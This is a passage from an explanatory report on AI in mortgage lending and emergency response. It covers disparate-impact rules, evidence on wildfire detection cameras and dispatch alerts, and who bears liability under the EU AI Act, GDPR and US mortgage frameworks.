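New Jersey has gone furthest in the other direction. In December 2025, it adopted a detailed disparate impact rule that covers home lending, and state officials have said that the rule's provisions on automated tools apply to lenders. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued on 3 September 2026. Romero (2026) describes its claims in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association says the rule lets a challenger rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without showing that the gap is statistically meaningful, and requires the lender to prove that no less discriminatory method would have worked. In its view, the surest way for a lender to avoid liability is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on these claims when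 Romero wrote.

The association's last point applies to the search for a less discriminatory model. A lender running such a search considers race when it compares candidate models, though the chosen model applies the same rule to every applicant without using their race. Supporters see this as removing an unnecessary barrier. But the CFPB's new commentary condemns neutral factors used as proxies with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people by race. An opponent could argue that this covers a model chosen because it approves more Black applicants. Until the courts decide which searches are lawful, a lender in New Jersey could therefore face a claim either for failing to search or for how it searched.

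### Which disagreements evidence can settle

A lender can use data on the borrowers it approved to check whether its score is calibrated for each group. It can count the candidate models that are as accurate as its current one and measure how much each narrows the gap in approvals between groups. It can also buy rent records for applicants with little credit history and test whether they improve its predictions. Lenders have most of the data needed to answer these factual questions.

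Researchers could also study whether disparate impact liability changes what lenders do. Since July 2026, federal law has allowed disparate impact claims for mortgages but, on the CFPB's reading, not for car loans. If approval gaps between similar applicants widened for car loans and stayed the same for mortgages, that would suggest the threat of these claims had restrained lenders. The comparison would be imperfect because federal agencies are retreating from enforcement in both markets and car lenders mostly don't record race.

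Such studies cannot settle which row of the first table a lender should choose. Someone who thinks a lender should treat equal risks equally will accept that it refuses 44.9% of good borrowers in group B. Someone who thinks a good borrower's chances should not depend on her group will want that figure to fall, even if the lender has to approve riskier loans. Evidence can show what the second policy costs, which was $2.9 million in the example. That amount depends on whose costs count, and it does not show who ought to pay. The 400 good borrowers the lender refused did not cause the difference in default rates, and the lender may not have caused it either.

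## Whether AI alarms and triage improve emergency response

Fairness is an issue in firefighting too, because someone decides which valleys get cameras first, but that choice matters only if the cameras help. Agencies and vendors usually measure the benefit by how many minutes before the first emergency call a camera detects a fire. Those minutes are easier to count than the homes or lives they might save.

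### From a camera image to an alert

Most ALERTCalifornia sites have two cameras. One makes a full rotation every two minutes and takes six frames each time, according to *Fighting damaging wildfires with smart technology* by Axis Communications, which supplies the cameras. Emergency staff can steer and zoom the other. Software compares the frames and alerts Cal Fire if a change might be smoke. Each alert includes a percentage of certainty and an estimated location, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography. A single camera shows a plume's direction but only roughly how far away it is, so the system also compares camera angles to verify the position, according to Microsoft, which helped improve the software. Cal Fire staff then look at the images and decide whether they show a wildfire, a campfire, a farmer's planned burn or fog.

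Pano AI, a San Francisco company, sells a similar service to utilities, forestry businesses and public agencies. In *How satellites and AI cameras are detecting wildfires*, Tracy (2026) describes a model that sorts images into smoke and no smoke by day and looks for heat at night. Pano's own analysts check each detection, then send the fire agency a text message and an email. This saves dispatchers time, but the agency never sees the detections that the analysts dismissed. To find out how many real fires the analysts rejected, Pano would have to keep those images and compare them with later fire reports.

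Both networks check every alert because many harmless things look like smoke from a distance. Sonia Kastner, Pano's chief executive, recalls in KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026) that the company's early software mistook a snow blower on a Colorado mountain for a fire. She adds that for crews already fighting active fires, "the last thing you want is false alarms." A large camera network can produce a great many false alarms, as the earlier alarm-load calculation showed.

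Early figures from California give some idea of the error rate. In roughly the first two months of the AI's use in 2023, it alerted Cal Fire to 128 incidents before anyone called 911, and Cal Fire confirmed 77 of them (60%) as fires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires?* (2023). Microsoft's account of the same two months mentions only the 77 confirmed fires.

Under the invented costs used earlier, a dispatcher should send an engine without waiting for a check once the chance of a fire exceeds about 29%, and 60% is well above that. Cal Fire seems to do something in between. Phillip SeLegue, its intelligence chief, told Tracy that when a detection arrives, "we're already starting the process of sending resources to it." But human operators review alerts before crews deploy, according to Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires before 911 calls* (2026). Both accounts can be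 true if staff prepare the response while a colleague checks the picture.

### Counting California's early detections

SeLegue gave two very different figures for 2025. He told KBIA's reporter that the cameras detected 915 fires before the public reported them. On the Axis page, he says the system alerted Cal Fire to 3,600 fires, over half of them before any 911 report, which would be more than 1,800. The table compares both figures with earlier seasons. The 2023 row comes from ALERTCalifornia and the 2024 row from Government Technology.

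| Season | Fires the network picked up | Found before any 911 call | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Over 1,200 | Over 360 | Over 30% |
| 2024 | 1,668 | 636 | 38% |
| 2025, KBIA | Not given | 915 | Not given |
| 2025, Axis | 3,600 | Over 1,800 | Over 50% |

SeLegue does not explain the difference in either place, but the wording of other accounts suggests that the figures count different things. SecurityInfoWatch describes the 3,600 as incidents in which the network "supported response efforts", which could include fires that callers reported first and dispatchers then watched through the cameras. If "over half" applies only to fires that the AI itself detected, 915 early detections imply about 1,800 detections in all, a plausible rise from 1,668 the year before.

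The 915 figure may also leave out some land. *Governor Newsom highlights robust investments in fire prevention*, from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, says the cameras made over 900 early detections "on state lands" but gives no year. Axios reports more than 900 in California in 2025. StateScoop gave 915 as the number of cameras with AI, which looks like a mix-up, but the Cal OES and Axios figures both count fires. About 900 is therefore the safer figure for early detections, and the 3,600 probably counts every fire on which the network helped. If so, the earlier examples should have assumed about five detected fires a day instead of ten, and an agency would need twice as long to prove a given failure rate.

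The percentages are also easy to misread. Infobae's *California utiliza inteligencia artificial y cientos de cámaras para detectar los incendios* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that AI has been the first to identify 51% of the state's fires since 2023. But Government Technology's figures show 7,553 fires in Cal Fire's jurisdiction in 2024, so the 636 early detections were about 8% of that year's total. The larger percentages make sense only as a share of the fires that the network detected.

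SeLegue told the Santa Barbara Independent that the 636 were detections made before the dispatch computer had a record of the incident. A caller might already have been describing the smoke to another agency by then, and a detection ten seconds ahead of that record counts the same as one an hour ahead.

### Minutes and dollars outside California

Arizona Public Service, the state's largest electric utility, uses Pano's cameras. Its meteorologist Cindy Kobold says they detect fires about 45 minutes before the first 911 call on average, according to *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. But her colleague Scott Bordenkircher told Scientific American that the cameras were sometimes ahead by "10 to 15 to 25 minutes".

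These statements need not conflict. If nine fires had a lead of 20 minutes and one in a remote canyon had four and a half hours, the average would be 45 minutes. The average also depends on which fires the utility counts. Excluding fires that a caller reported first would raise it, and a fire that nobody phones in has no lead to measure.

Pano claims it detected 725 US wildfires in 2025. Its co-founder Arvind Satyam says in Boise State Public Radio's *AI technology expands in the Mountain West to reduce wildfires* that the company was the first to report roughly half of them. He puts the price at about $50,000 a year per site, while the Associated Press gives the same amount per camera. Pano has about 700 sites and, according to Tracy, more than 1,400 cameras, so the Associated Press figure would roughly double the average price per site.

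At the lower price, 700 sites cost $35 million a year, or about $48,000 for each detection and $97,000 for each fire that Pano reported first. Infobae reports that ALERTCalifornia has a budget of up to $14 million, or about $15,000 for each of its 915 early detections. Both estimates are rough. Pano was adding sites between the two years its figures come from, and its fee also covers risk analysis. ALERTCalifornia's cameras also help agencies watch for floods and mudslides. Whether either network is worth its price depends on how much damage the extra minutes prevent.

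### Why an earlier alert may not mean a smaller fire

Most fires never make the news, so the networks' supporters have weak evidence when they cite the fires nobody hears about as successes. Cal Fire's goal is to hold 95% of its fires to ten acres or less, as SeLegue told CBS News in 2023, when the AI was new. If 95% of the 915 fires would have stayed that small without an early alert, the alerts could have kept at most 46 fires from passing ten acres. If they succeeded with a fifth of those, they prevented about nine larger fires. That could easily justify the budget if one of the nine would have reached a town, but we can't tell from the count of 915 whether the alerts prevented any larger fires.

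Cameras also tend to gain their longest leads over callers on less dangerous fires. Many people see and report the plume from a fast-growing fire, while a fire smouldering in an empty valley may burn for hours before anyone calls. Cancer screening has a similar bias. It picks up slow tumours more often than fast ones, which makes the patients it finds look healthier. For the same reason, comparing fires that cameras found first with fires that callers found first would make the cameras look more effective than they are.

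Comparing places with and without cameras is no easier, because agencies mostly use the technology in high-risk areas with few residents, the Associated Press reports. More fires may escape there because the land is dry and steep, making the cameras look useless, or less property may burn because there is less of it, making them look effective. The AP also notes that cameras help little in cities, where people notice fires quickly anyway. They also help little with some of the most destructive fires, those driven by hurricane-force winds like the ones in Los Angeles in January 2025, because the flames move too fast for early notice to matter much.

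The 2019 Kincade Fire is at most evidence that cameras help, not that AI does, because ALERTCalifornia added its AI only in 2023. The programme often compares that fire with the 2017 fires in Napa and Sonoma counties, which killed dozens of people, and Infobae repeats the comparison. After new cameras went up in the region, staff detected the Kincade Fire early and watched it remotely, and nobody died. But the comparison is between one fire and several others, and the weather and evacuations also differed.

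Finally, an alert puts out no fires. If a fire spreads outwards at a steady speed, its area grows with the square of the time since it started:

area on arrival with the alert / area on arrival without it = ((*T* − *m*) / *T*)²

Here *T* is the time from ignition to the first crew's arrival without the alert, and *m* is the number of minutes the alert saves. A 20-minute lead cuts the area the crew faces by 56% when *T* is one hour, but by only 21% when *T* is three hours. If every engine is already at another fire, the lead doesn't help until one is free. Tracy reported in August 2026 that the United States had already had more fires and more burnt acreage than by the same point in any of the previous ten years. In such a season, additional money might do more good if spent on crews than on alerts.

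All the results above come from agencies, companies and their partners, and none has a comparison group that would separate the effect of the alerts from the other explanations. A 20-minute head start on a remote fire still very probably helps if an engine is nearby. But the size of the benefit is unknown, and a fire chief needs to know it when choosing between cameras and engines.

### The Copenhagen trial

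Emergency medicine has better evidence, because researchers in Copenhagen randomised AI alerts during live calls. Blomberg and colleagues (2021) reported the trial in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*. A dispatcher who recognises that a person's heart has stopped can coach the caller through chest compressions until the ambulance arrives.

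The software analysed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert for a random half of the flagged calls and followed the usual protocol without an alert for the rest. Cardiac arrest was confirmed in 654 of the flagged calls.

| | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged calls | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests among them | 318 | 336 |
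| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The model alone identified 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers without alerts, though it also raised more false alarms. Yet the 2.6-percentage-point difference in the last row of the table was not statistically significant.

One reason is that dispatchers already recognised most of the arrests that the model flagged. Without alerts, they recognised 90.5% of these arrests, compared with 77.5% of all arrests, so the calls that were easy for the model seem to have been easy for people too. Only 32 flagged arrests in the group without alerts went unrecognised, which left little room for improvement. The alerts were also wrong about seven times out of eight, which gave dispatchers good reason to trust their own judgement.

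The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 points worse with alerts to 6.8 points better. By the sample-size formula used earlier for underwriters, reliably detecting a true gain of 2.6 points would take about 1,740 confirmed arrests in each group, more than five times as many as the trial had. Alerts could therefore still provide a useful gain, but the result refutes the assumption that a model that outperforms dispatchers on its own will improve their work by the full difference in performance.

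Wildfire cameras have an advantage over the Copenhagen software because they can raise an alert when nobody has called. The Copenhagen dispatchers were already on the phone with someone who could describe the patient. Brent Pascua, a Cal Fire battalion chief, told the Associated Press that in a few cases crews have put out a fire that nobody ever reported to 911. The Copenhagen result is a closer guide to what to expect from cameras in a suburb, where someone would soon call about the fire anyway.

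### Watch Duty's radio transcripts

AI can also shorten a later delay, between dispatching crews and warning residents. Watch Duty, a nonprofit app run by active and retired firefighters, dispatchers and other responders, warns the public about wildfires. Its volunteers learn of many fires from fire-service radio, and one volunteer may have to follow up to 20 channels. Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026) describes a tool that Google engineers built with the nonprofit, using more than 20,000 hours of old recordings. The tool turns radio traffic into searchable text and flags a possible new fire in under 30 seconds. A volunteer verifies the fire before Watch Duty alerts anyone.

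Google reports that the tool reduced the word error rate on poor-quality radio audio from 38% to 22.34%. The word error rate counts the wrong, missing and added words in a transcript and divides them by the number of words actually spoken:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A rate of 22.34% still means more than one error for every five words. If errors were independent, a ten-word message would be error-free only about 8% of the time, compared with under 1% at the old rate. But errors tend to cluster in bursts of static, so many real messages will be clean and others unusable. The measure also weights all words equally. Dropping "uh" and turning "Fifteenth Street" into "Fiftieth Street" each count as one error, but the second could send a warning to the wrong neighbourhood.

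With that error rate, the volunteer's check is essential. The software picks out a few moments worth a person's attention from about 400 channels, which carry more than 200 hours of speech a day, and the volunteer can replay the audio or look at a camera. Checking a false flag takes a volunteer a minute or so, while a false warning could wake thousands of people. Watch Duty's most urgent alerts sound even on phones set to silent. An unchecked message can also spread widely, as Los Angeles County's mistaken evacuation alert did in 2025.

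One night in July 2026, the tool flagged the first radio dispatch for the Railroad Fire in Washington State. Watch Duty's team confirmed the fire and sent its first overnight critical alert, which Google credits with helping residents evacuate before the flames reached homes. Google is describing its own product, and it doesn't say how many dispatches the tool missed or how long volunteers took to verify a flag. The share of volunteers satisfied with their transcription tools rose from 35.3% to 92.3%, which suggests that the tool makes their work easier but does not show that residents get warnings sooner. The tool can also transcribe a dispatch only after somebody has noticed the fire and called it in.

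### Putting out fires without a crew

If crews are the limiting factor, one option is to send machines that can fight fires without them. XPRIZE Wildfire, an $11 million contest launched in 2023, has a track for such machines. Each team has ten minutes to find and suppress a high-risk fire somewhere in 1,000 square kilometres of difficult terrain, and must leave decoy fires alone. A separate track covers detecting fires from space.

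The ten-minute limit is severe. A square of 1,000 square kilometres is about 32 kilometres on each side, so a drone based at its centre may have to fly 22 kilometres to reach a corner. It would have to average about 134 kilometres an hour if detection took no time, and 224 if detection and checking took four minutes. A team could instead station several drones around the area, at greater expense. FireSat, a planned fleet of 50 satellites whose first three are already in orbit, aims to detect new fires within 20 minutes of ignition, which is twice the contest's limit.

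Such a schedule leaves little time for the human check that every system above relies on. The decoys are a sensible test of whether software can do without that check, because a false alarm could lead a drone to drop water on a campfire or a planned burn. Even so, a contest can show only that a machine can put out a staged fire. An agency would also need to know how the drones behave in high wind, in smoke, and in airspace where crewed aircraft are working. It could begin by letting drones fly to an alert and send back pictures, requiring a person to authorise each drop, and recording how often that person refuses.

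### Measuring losses instead of minutes

An agency could run a field trial of smoke detection without hiding alerts from anyone. Camera networks grow a few sites at a time, so the agency could draw lots to decide which areas get cameras first. ALERTCalifornia hopes to expand from about 1,300 cameras to 1,800, according to Infobae, and New Mexico's legislature has approved money for more cameras in high-risk areas. Officials would list twice as many suitable areas as they could equip in the first year, choose half at random to equip first, and equip the rest later, leaving the areas that wait no worse off than they are now.

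The researchers would then compare the two sets of areas, keeping each area in the set the draw assigned it to. They would count every fire, whether or not a camera saw it first, which removes the bias towards slow fires.

Measuring final fire size, the obvious outcome, would require a very large trial. Suppose 5% of fires grow past ten acres without cameras and 4% with them. The same formula gives about 6,700 fires in each group. Because fires in one area share weather and crews, the researchers would have to multiply the sample by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of fires in each area and *r* is the correlation between them. With 20 fires in each area and a correlation of 0.02, they would need about 9,300 in each group. That is roughly two and a half years of all the fires in Cal Fire's jurisdiction, and the trial would take longer because it would cover only part of that jurisdiction.

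A better main measure would be the fire's area when the first crew arrives. This can be measured for every fire, so the trial could detect a difference with far fewer fires, and a faster alert should affect it first. The researchers would still record final size, injuries, homes lost and the cost of suppression, along with wasted trips and any districts those trips left uncovered. They should also record whether an engine was free when each alert came in, because if cameras shrink fires only on days when engines are available, the agency would know to buy more engines next.

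A second random draw could test triage within the equipped areas. On randomly chosen shifts, dispatchers would send an engine immediately to any alert above a set confidence level. On other shifts, they would wait for the visual check. The agency could then compare the minutes saved at real fires with the trips wasted on dust and fog, and set its threshold from its own records.

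## Who answers for a wrong decision

The rules on who pays for errors affect a system's design before any case reaches court, because an organisation is most willing to pay for trials, extra cameras and longer reviews when it bears the cost of the errors they prevent. In the earlier mortgage example, refusing a good applicant costs the lender $6,000 in lost profit and the household $14,000. Suppose an extra check costs $60 a file and prevents one wrongful denial in every 200 files, which comes to $12,000 per denial prevented. A lender that counts only its own money won't pay for the check, although the lender and household together would gain $8,000 each time it prevented a denial. If the lender had to compensate the household, the check would save it more than it cost.

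### Two errors, traced through four parties

Suppose an applicant has two jobs, but the lender's document software reads the pay slips from only one. Her debts then look too high for her income, and the lender refuses her. Or suppose a detector raises a weak alert for smoke in fog, an analyst closes the alert, and the fire reaches a row of houses.

| Party | Part in the wrongful denial | Part in the missed fire | Likely cost to that party |
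|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Trained it on few people with two jobs | Trained it on few images of smoke in fog | Some damage to its reputation |
| Vendor of the finished product | Shows an income total but not the pages the software skipped | Marked down hazy images after customers complained about false alarms | Whatever its contract allows, and perhaps a customer |
| Lender or fire agency | Bought the product on its overall accuracy and allows 20 minutes per refusal | Never tested the detector in fog and has one analyst at night | $6,000 that the lender never knows it lost; firefighting costs and public anger for the agency |
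| Person who signed off | Confirmed the refusal from a summary | Closed the alert after 20 seconds | Discipline, or a lost job |

The applicant and the residents lose most, but they don't appear in the table because they had no part in either decision. They may also have nobody to sue. In California, for example, people generally cannot sue a public agency for failing to provide fire protection. But courts can make electric utilities pay for fires that their lines start. PG&E, California's largest utility, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 facing an estimated $30 billion in wildfire liabilities. This risk helps explain why utilities buy smoke cameras.

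### Blame falls on the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that the person nearest to an automated system tends to take the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that blaming the nearest person similarly protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

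One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators thought this meant the valve was shut. Much of the early blame fell on them, although the designers had given them a misleading display.

The operator sometimes deserves part of the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her, and Uber had the car's built-in emergency braking turned off whenever the software was driving. Federal investigators criticised Uber's safety practices, but they also found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors did not charge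 Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment.

A fairer way to assign responsibility is to ask what the person could see and what she had the time and authority to change. The underwriter who saw only a summary could not have known about the second job. She would bear more responsibility if she could have opened the pay slips missing from the summary with one click and had an hour to look.

Ordinary logs make it easy to blame the last person who handled a decision. They record the analyst's name and the exact time she closed the alert, but not the vendor's decision to give hazy images lower scores. Engineers can correct this by recording every change to a model, threshold or staffing level, along with the name of whoever approved it.

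### The EU AI Act's duties as design requirements

The EU's AI Act places duties on organisations further up the chain. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) explains that point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls or that dispatch or prioritise emergency services, including firefighters.

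Software that ranks fires for dispatch clearly falls under point 5(d), but a camera that only flags possible smoke for an analyst may not. The Act also exempts some listed systems that perform a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. Credit scoring does not qualify because the exemption excludes systems that profile individuals. According to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which lawyers wrote and Microsoft promoted, a vendor that claims the exemption must still document its reasons and register the system. The vendor no longer has to publish those reasons, so residents cannot look them up, though an authority can request them.

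The Act divides most duties between the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A deployer can become a provider. CMS gives the example of a company using a general-purpose AI product to build a tool for ranking job candidates. By the same logic, a bank that set up an office chatbot to score loan applicants could take on a provider's duties.

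Lexaris' *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) lists the requirements for high-risk systems by article. According to SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, the deployer's duties start with following the system's instructions for use. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* also requires public authorities, and anyone using a system to evaluate creditworthiness, to assess its impact on fundamental rights before using it. The table gives one way to turn these duties into design requirements, and is much more specific than the Act.

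| Duty | Mortgage approval | Wildfire dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | List the ways a good applicant could be refused, and test each before release | Rehearse fog, dead cameras and a shortage of engines before release |
| Data quality (Article 10) | Count training files for each type of income, and refer types with too few | Count training images for each district by season, hour and weather |
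| Logs (Article 12) | Keep the documents, model version, output and reasons until the loan's result is known | Keep images that scored below the alert threshold, so that engineers can trace a missed fire |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Show the underwriter the source documents and let her reverse a refusal | Let the dispatcher send an engine without the software's agreement |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | State the rates of both lending errors, and how selective labels limit them | State missed fires and false alarms separately for clear, foggy and night conditions |
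| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Identify who is most likely to suffer a wrongful denial, and who will hear complaints | Identify the districts with the weakest coverage, and their backup |

The Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months, although financial law may require banks to keep them longer. Most defaults take more than six months to appear, so a lender that kept its logs only that long would meet the Act's minimum but delete them before it knew which approvals were mistakes.

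Breaking these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the money does not go to the person harmed. Each EU country decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined. Under a separate EU directive on defective products, people can claim for injuries and damaged homes caused by defective software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. The directive does not cover a purely financial loss, such as the cost of a wrongly refused mortgage.

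#### The new dates, and what happens to older systems

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public fire service could therefore run its existing dispatch software until 2030 without meeting these duties, while a private lender could run an unchanged credit model indefinitely.

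The exemption applies to a type and model of system, not to each copy. A vendor that lawfully installed one copy of a scoring system in November 2027 could go on selling identical copies afterwards. CMS calls this a "strategically valuable opportunity" to gain time. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to leave old designs unchanged. A credit model may need major changes after a recession, but a vendor might put them off to keep the exemption.

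### The right to contest an automated credit decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in the EU, including borrowers, the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance if the decision is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents. In those cases the lender must still let the applicant give her side, get a person to intervene, and contest the decision.

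For years, it was unclear whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied to a credit bureau that calculates scores for lenders. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau, argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the bureau would have owed the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen.

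The Court ruled on what an explanation must contain in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to show how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

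The applicant with two jobs could learn from such an explanation that her second income was missing. If the SCHUFA ruling applied to Fannie Mae's underwriting software, Fannie Mae might owe her an explanation too. In the United States, however, the lender sends the adverse action notice. Residents have no comparable right under Article 22 after a missed fire, because the detector did not make a decision based on their personal data.

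### The American route through contracts

US mortgage lenders face similar demands from the companies that buy their loans. Freddie Mac published a framework for lenders' use of AI in December 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, *Freddie Mac issues guidelines for AI use by mortgage companies*, 2025). The framework, in section 1302.8 of Freddie Mac's Guide, took effect in March 2026. Fannie Mae's version, Lender Letter LL-2026-04, took effect on 6 August and builds on Freddie Mac's (Cooley, *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*, 2026). Both companies now make AI governance a condition of selling them loans (Best Law Firms, *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders*). This condition also applies to nonbank lenders that banking regulators do not supervise.

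The April version of Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) requires lenders to have written policies for developing, using and maintaining AI, and for measuring and managing its risks. Each policy needs an owner who reviews it at least once a year. If Fannie Mae asks, the lender must promptly disclose what AI it uses, how and why, and with what safeguards. The lender must also manage its vendors' use of AI at least as strictly as its own. The April version does not set a maximum error rate or require lenders to look for wrongful denials. Fannie Mae updated the document on 21 October, according to its *Servicing Policy Communications* page.

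#### Why the lender pays for a vendor's mistake

Lenders have a stronger incentive that predates these rules. When a lender sells a loan to Fannie Mae, it makes contractual promises, called warranties, that the loan meets Fannie Mae's requirements and that the information about it is accurate. If a warranty proves false, Fannie Mae can require the lender to buy the loan back or cover the loss, even if a vendor's software caused the error.

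Suppose a borrower earns $7,600 a month and her debt payments, including the new mortgage, are $4,000 a month. That is 53% of her income, above the 50% limit for loans that go through Desktop Underwriter. A vendor's software misreads her income as $8,600, which brings the ratio down to 47%, and Desktop Underwriter approves the loan. She later defaults. Fannie Mae finds the error and returns the loan to the lender, which loses $60,000.

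The vendor charges $5 a file for 10,000 files a year, and its contract limits its liability to one year's fees, or $50,000. If the software causes five $60,000 losses in a year, the lender loses $300,000 and recovers at most $50,000. Preventing those errors would therefore be worth up to $25 a file to the lender but only $5 to the vendor, which is best able to fix the software. A lender can narrow this gap by negotiating a higher liability limit or by testing the software itself.

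When Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter software approves a loan, Fannie Mae waives certain lender warranties about the borrower's creditworthiness, provided that the lender entered accurate data. Fannie Mae therefore bears most of the risk of errors in its risk model, while the lender bears the risk of errors in the data.

Warranties apply only to loans that a lender has made and sold. A lender that wrongly refuses the applicant with two jobs has no loan to sell and gives no warranty. The contract therefore gives lenders more reason to prevent bad approvals than wrongful denials, and it makes refusal the safer choice for them when the software's estimate of an applicant's income is uncertain.

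#### Outputs that change between runs

To find out who caused an error, an auditor would normally rerun the file through the same software. This is less reliable with a large language model, which can give different answers to identical inputs because it usually chooses its words partly at random. The developer may also have updated the model since the original decision.

Suppose a model misreads a particular pay slip in 3% of runs. An auditor who reruns the model once has a 97% chance of seeing the correct income, and could wrongly conclude that an employee had typed the wrong number. She would need about 100 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake again. Engineers can reduce the variation by making the model always choose the most likely word, but this doesn't always eliminate it.

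The lender therefore needs to save the original output. TRUE, a technology vendor, recommends this and wants lenders to keep evidence of where each figure came from, how someone validated it, whether a user changed it and how it entered the loan file (*TRUE Releases AI Governance Guide Ahead Of Fannie Mae Deadline*, National Mortgage Professional, 2026). TRUE has a commercial interest, but the advice is sound, because an auditor may be unable to recreate a lost output. Having the model read each document three times and taking the majority answer would cut a random 3% error rate to about 0.3%, but it would not help with a pay slip that the model misreads every time.

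### What replaced the banks' model-risk guidance

From 2011, US banks followed SR 11-7, guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or misused. Three banking regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still advises banks to have independent experts challenge their models and to check a vendor's model against real outcomes, even if the vendor keeps its code secret.

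However, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

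The new guidance excludes generative AI, such as the language models that read pay slips, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. It also excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules, so the miscalculated attorneys' fees in Wells Fargo's loan-modification software might not count as a model error.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. The OCC (2026) calls this technology "Super Intelligence" and includes credit decisions among its uses. It suggests that banks could apply stricter controls where a failure would have worse consequences, however sophisticated the software is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need more control than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider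 keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions, which would help when outputs vary. But the framework creates no new requirements, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes its language as largely permissive.

### Do duties of process reduce errors?

The AI Act and the American contract rules both require organisations to follow a process, such as assessing risks, naming someone responsible and keeping records. The AI Act covers fire dispatch as well as lending and lets a public authority enforce it, while the American rules cover only mortgages and leave enforcement to two companies whose main concern is the loans they buy. Warranties, by contrast, make the lender pay for a bad result even if it followed every procedure.

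A required process can help people find errors they would otherwise miss. A developer that has to count its training files by type of income will notice that it has few from people with two jobs. But the count helps only if somebody then collects more files or refers those applicants to an underwriter.

Studies of surgical checklists offer some evidence on whether completing a required form reduces errors. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced a checklist. Ontario later required its hospitals to use one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared death rates at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted checklists. The rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due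 to chance, although the hospitals reported very high compliance. Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve because their death rate was already lower. Even so, a regulator should not treat a completed form as proof that errors have fallen.

Nobody has comparable results for the AI rules, which are either very new or not yet in force. Fannie Mae could test its own rules by telling a randomly chosen group of lenders that independent reviewers would recheck a sample of their refusals against the original documents. The other lenders would only have to keep the required policies. At the end of the year, reviewers would secretly recheck the same number of refusals from both groups. If mistaken refusals fell only among the lenders that expected a check, the written policies alone would not have been enough to reduce them.

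Detecting a fall in mistaken refusals from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 files in each group, by the sample-size formula used earlier, and more if mistakes cluster within lenders. The reviewers could count only mistakes that show up in the documents, such as a missing income, because no one can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

European governments could run a similar test before the 2030 deadline by drawing lots to decide which fire services comply early. They would compare how many fires each group's systems missed, using reports from callers and crews to identify the missed fires. Detecting a fall in missed fires from 10% to 8% would take at least 3,200 fires in each group.
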